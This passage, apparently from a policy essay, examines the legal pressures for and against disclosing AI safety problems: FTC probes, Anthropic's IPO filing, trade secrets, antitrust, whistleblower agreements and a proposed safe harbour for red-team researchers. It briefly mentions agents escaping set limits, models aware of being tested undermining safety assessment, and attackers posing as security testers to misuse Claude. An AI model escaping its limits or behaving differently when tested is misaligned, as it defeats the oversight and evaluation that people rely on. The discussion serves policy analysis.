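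The request for marketing material suggests how disclosure could hurt a company. If a developer advertises that its agents stay within set limits and then reports that one escaped, the report could become evidence that the advertisement was deceptive. The company could reduce that risk by claiming less in its advertising.

The inquiry doesn't yet show that the FTC punishes companies for disclosing problems. Keith (2026), in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*, reports that the agency hasn't said whether it found any violation. She adds that the investigation had reportedly been under way for months, so OpenAI's disclosures in late September can't have started it. Subpoenas also reach unpublished documents, so a company that hid an incident could have to explain both the incident and the secrecy.

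### What a company must tell its investors

A company that offers shares to the public in the United States has to describe the risks in a registration statement, and investors can sue if that statement contains a serious misstatement or omission. Anthropic filed its statement, known as an S-1, on 26 October. Of its 335 pages, 93 describe risks, compared with 38 in SpaceX's filing, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*.

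The filing seems to have made some information public sooner. Tech Trenches found that the S-1 mentioned a recent decision to delay pre-training for more than a month, five weeks before Amodei told the general public about the delay. Wang and Soni quote a warning in the draft prospectus that models' awareness of being tested seriously limits Anthropic's ability to assess their safety, which is relevant to how far readers should trust a system card.

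Investors mainly need to know what could reduce the value of their shares. Chakravorti (2026) objects in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* that the filing tells the public little about the risks to everyone else. Mowshowitz thinks in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the filing also plays down the danger and the company's willingness to pay for safety. A long list of risks can still omit failure rates and the number of incidents.

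Silence can cost a listed company more than disclosure, because describing a danger as merely possible can mislead investors if it has already happened. In March 2018 Google found that a flaw in its social network, Google+, had exposed private data from up to 500,000 accounts, but it didn't announce this. The Wall Street Journal revealed it in October, along with an internal memo warning that disclosure would attract regulators' attention. Shareholders sued Google's parent company, Alphabet, partly because it had reported no material change in its risks in its filings. An appeals court let the case continue in 2021, and Alphabet agreed in 2024 to pay $350 million.

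Before a company lists its shares, US law also restricts statements that could increase demand for them. A cautious lawyer might delay a safety report in case regulators treated it as promotion. That worry seems mostly unfounded, because companies can usually keep releasing ordinary factual information. Anthropic published its threat report in September 2026, the same month that Reuters saw the company's draft prospectus.

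### Privacy, trade secrets and competition law

Misuse findings usually come from users' conversations, and removing a user's name may not hide their identity. In 2006 the internet company AOL released about 20 million searches by some 650,000 users, with numbers in place of names. Reporters soon identified a woman in Georgia from her searches. Publishing raw conversations therefore poses a real privacy risk, but totals don't pose the same risk. A developer can report that it banned 400 accounts for fraud without exposing anyone.

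Contracts with business customers can prevent a developer from publishing even a general account of a safety problem. If a hospital's chatbot recommends the wrong dose, the developer may need the hospital's permission to describe the case, and the hospital has its own reasons to refuse. Some contracts also stop the developer from storing conversations, so it may never learn of such errors. There doesn't seem to be a public case of a customer suing an AI developer for publishing a safety finding. A developer could negotiate an exception in advance for anonymised reports.

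Trade secret law protects valuable information only while its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. If a developer publishes the design of a filter that blocks dangerous requests, rivals can copy it and the developer can't make it secret again. In December 2025 xAI sued California over a law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, claiming that it would force the company to give up trade secrets. This argument is weaker for safety results, because a rival can't rebuild a filter from knowing that it fails 3% of the time.

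US antitrust law, which bans agreements that unreasonably restrict competition, is sometimes given as a reason for rivals not to share findings. The legal risk is greatest when rivals exchange prices or plans. If one developer tells another that a certain prompt defeats its filter, the main effect is probably that the filter improves. In 2014 the FTC and the Justice Department advised that properly designed sharing of cybersecurity information was unlikely to break antitrust law. Nobody appears to have brought an antitrust case against AI developers for exchanging safety findings, and publishing the findings to everyone should carry even less legal risk.

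An agreement to slow down is much riskier than an exchange of test results, because rivals would be jointly limiting what they sell. ABC News reports that OpenAI's representatives have said they discussed a pause in development with companies including Anthropic and Google. Von Thun's phrase "safety cartel" fits that kind of agreement better than it fits sharing test results.

### Employees who could speak instead

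An employee might disclose a finding that her company won't publish, but agreements she has signed can forbid it. A non-disclosure agreement forbids her from revealing confidential information, such as an unpublished test result, and a non-disparagement agreement forbids her from criticizing the company, even if every fact in the criticism is already public.

In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing staff to promise never to criticise the company, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Altman apologised and said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's earned shares. The company then released most former employees from the promise. But the threat may have discouraged criticism even if OpenAI never carried it out, since an employee with most of her savings in the company's shares would hesitate to risk losing them.

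In March 2025, Meta obtained an emergency order from an arbitrator that stopped a former director, Sarah Wynn-Williams, from promoting her critical memoir. The Future of Life Institute considered Meta's written whistleblowing policy reasonable but criticised the company for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other ways.

The law protects some whistleblowers despite these agreements. Under US securities rules, companies may not stop anyone from reporting a possible violation to the Securities and Exchange Commission. Trade secret law protects people who reveal a secret in confidence to an official to report a suspected crime. California's SB 53 also protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report a serious danger to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues. The law also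 requires large developers to give staff an anonymous internal reporting channel.

SB 53's protection has large gaps. An engineer in another department who comes across a dangerous result may not qualify, and the act doesn't protect someone who takes a finding to a newspaper. European rules, which now cover breaches of the AI Act, do protect a person who goes public if the authorities failed to act on an earlier report, or if the danger to the public is imminent.

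Most US whistleblower protections apply only to reports of suspected lawbreaking, and a company can do something dangerous without breaking the law. A bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025 would protect AI workers who report serious dangers as well as legal violations, but Congress doesn't appear to have passed it. Anthropic's listing may have helped its staff a little, because a 2002 law protects employees of public companies who report suspected fraud on shareholders. That law might protect an employee who discovered that the company had given investors false test results, but probably not one who thought an accurately described model was too dangerous to release.

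### Outside researchers and the proposed safe harbour

Outside researchers usually have to accept a developer's terms of service to use its model, even though they haven't promised it secrecy. Those terms commonly forbid attempts to get around safeguards, which is what a red team does. A researcher who sends a thousand dangerous requests looks much like an attacker, so the company may close her account halfway through the study. She may also fear a legal claim under US laws against unauthorised computer access or circumventing technical protections.

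Midjourney banned the artist Reid Southen after he showed that its image generator could reproduce scenes from well-known films. Lawsuits seem to be rarer, but in a related case in 2023, the social network X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, the group that later tested ten chatbots, partly for collecting posts in breach of X's terms. A federal judge dismissed the case the next year and concluded that X was trying to punish the group for its criticism. Even a failed lawsuit can cost a small organisation a great deal in legal fees.

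In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) proposed that companies make two promises. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would agree not to sue people who test its models in good faith and follow accepted practice for disclosing flaws. Under a technical safe harbour, it would also agree not to close their accounts. To keep the company from choosing only friendly researchers, universities or another independent body could decide who qualifies, and researchers could appeal against a suspension.

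A company's promise wouldn't bind prosecutors or other companies, so in 2024 some researchers also sought an exemption from the US ban on circumventing technical protections. Groups representing copyright owners opposed it, and the Copyright Office declined to recommend it. The office reasoned that the researchers' difficulties came mainly from the platforms' control over accounts, which an exemption wouldn't change. This strengthens the case for the technical safe harbour, because protection from lawsuits does little for researchers who can no longer use the model.

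The main objection is that criminals could claim to be researchers. A developer that keeps an account open because its owner says she is testing the model might help her build a weapon. The espionage group that misused Claude in 2025 posed as security testers. Checking researchers' identities beforehand would reduce this risk but exclude people without the backing of a university or company, who may notice different faults. A developer could let anyone test for insults or bad medical advice, and require approval only for work on weapons and hacking. The developer would still learn what approved researchers were looking for, and might fix those faults before anyone had measured them.
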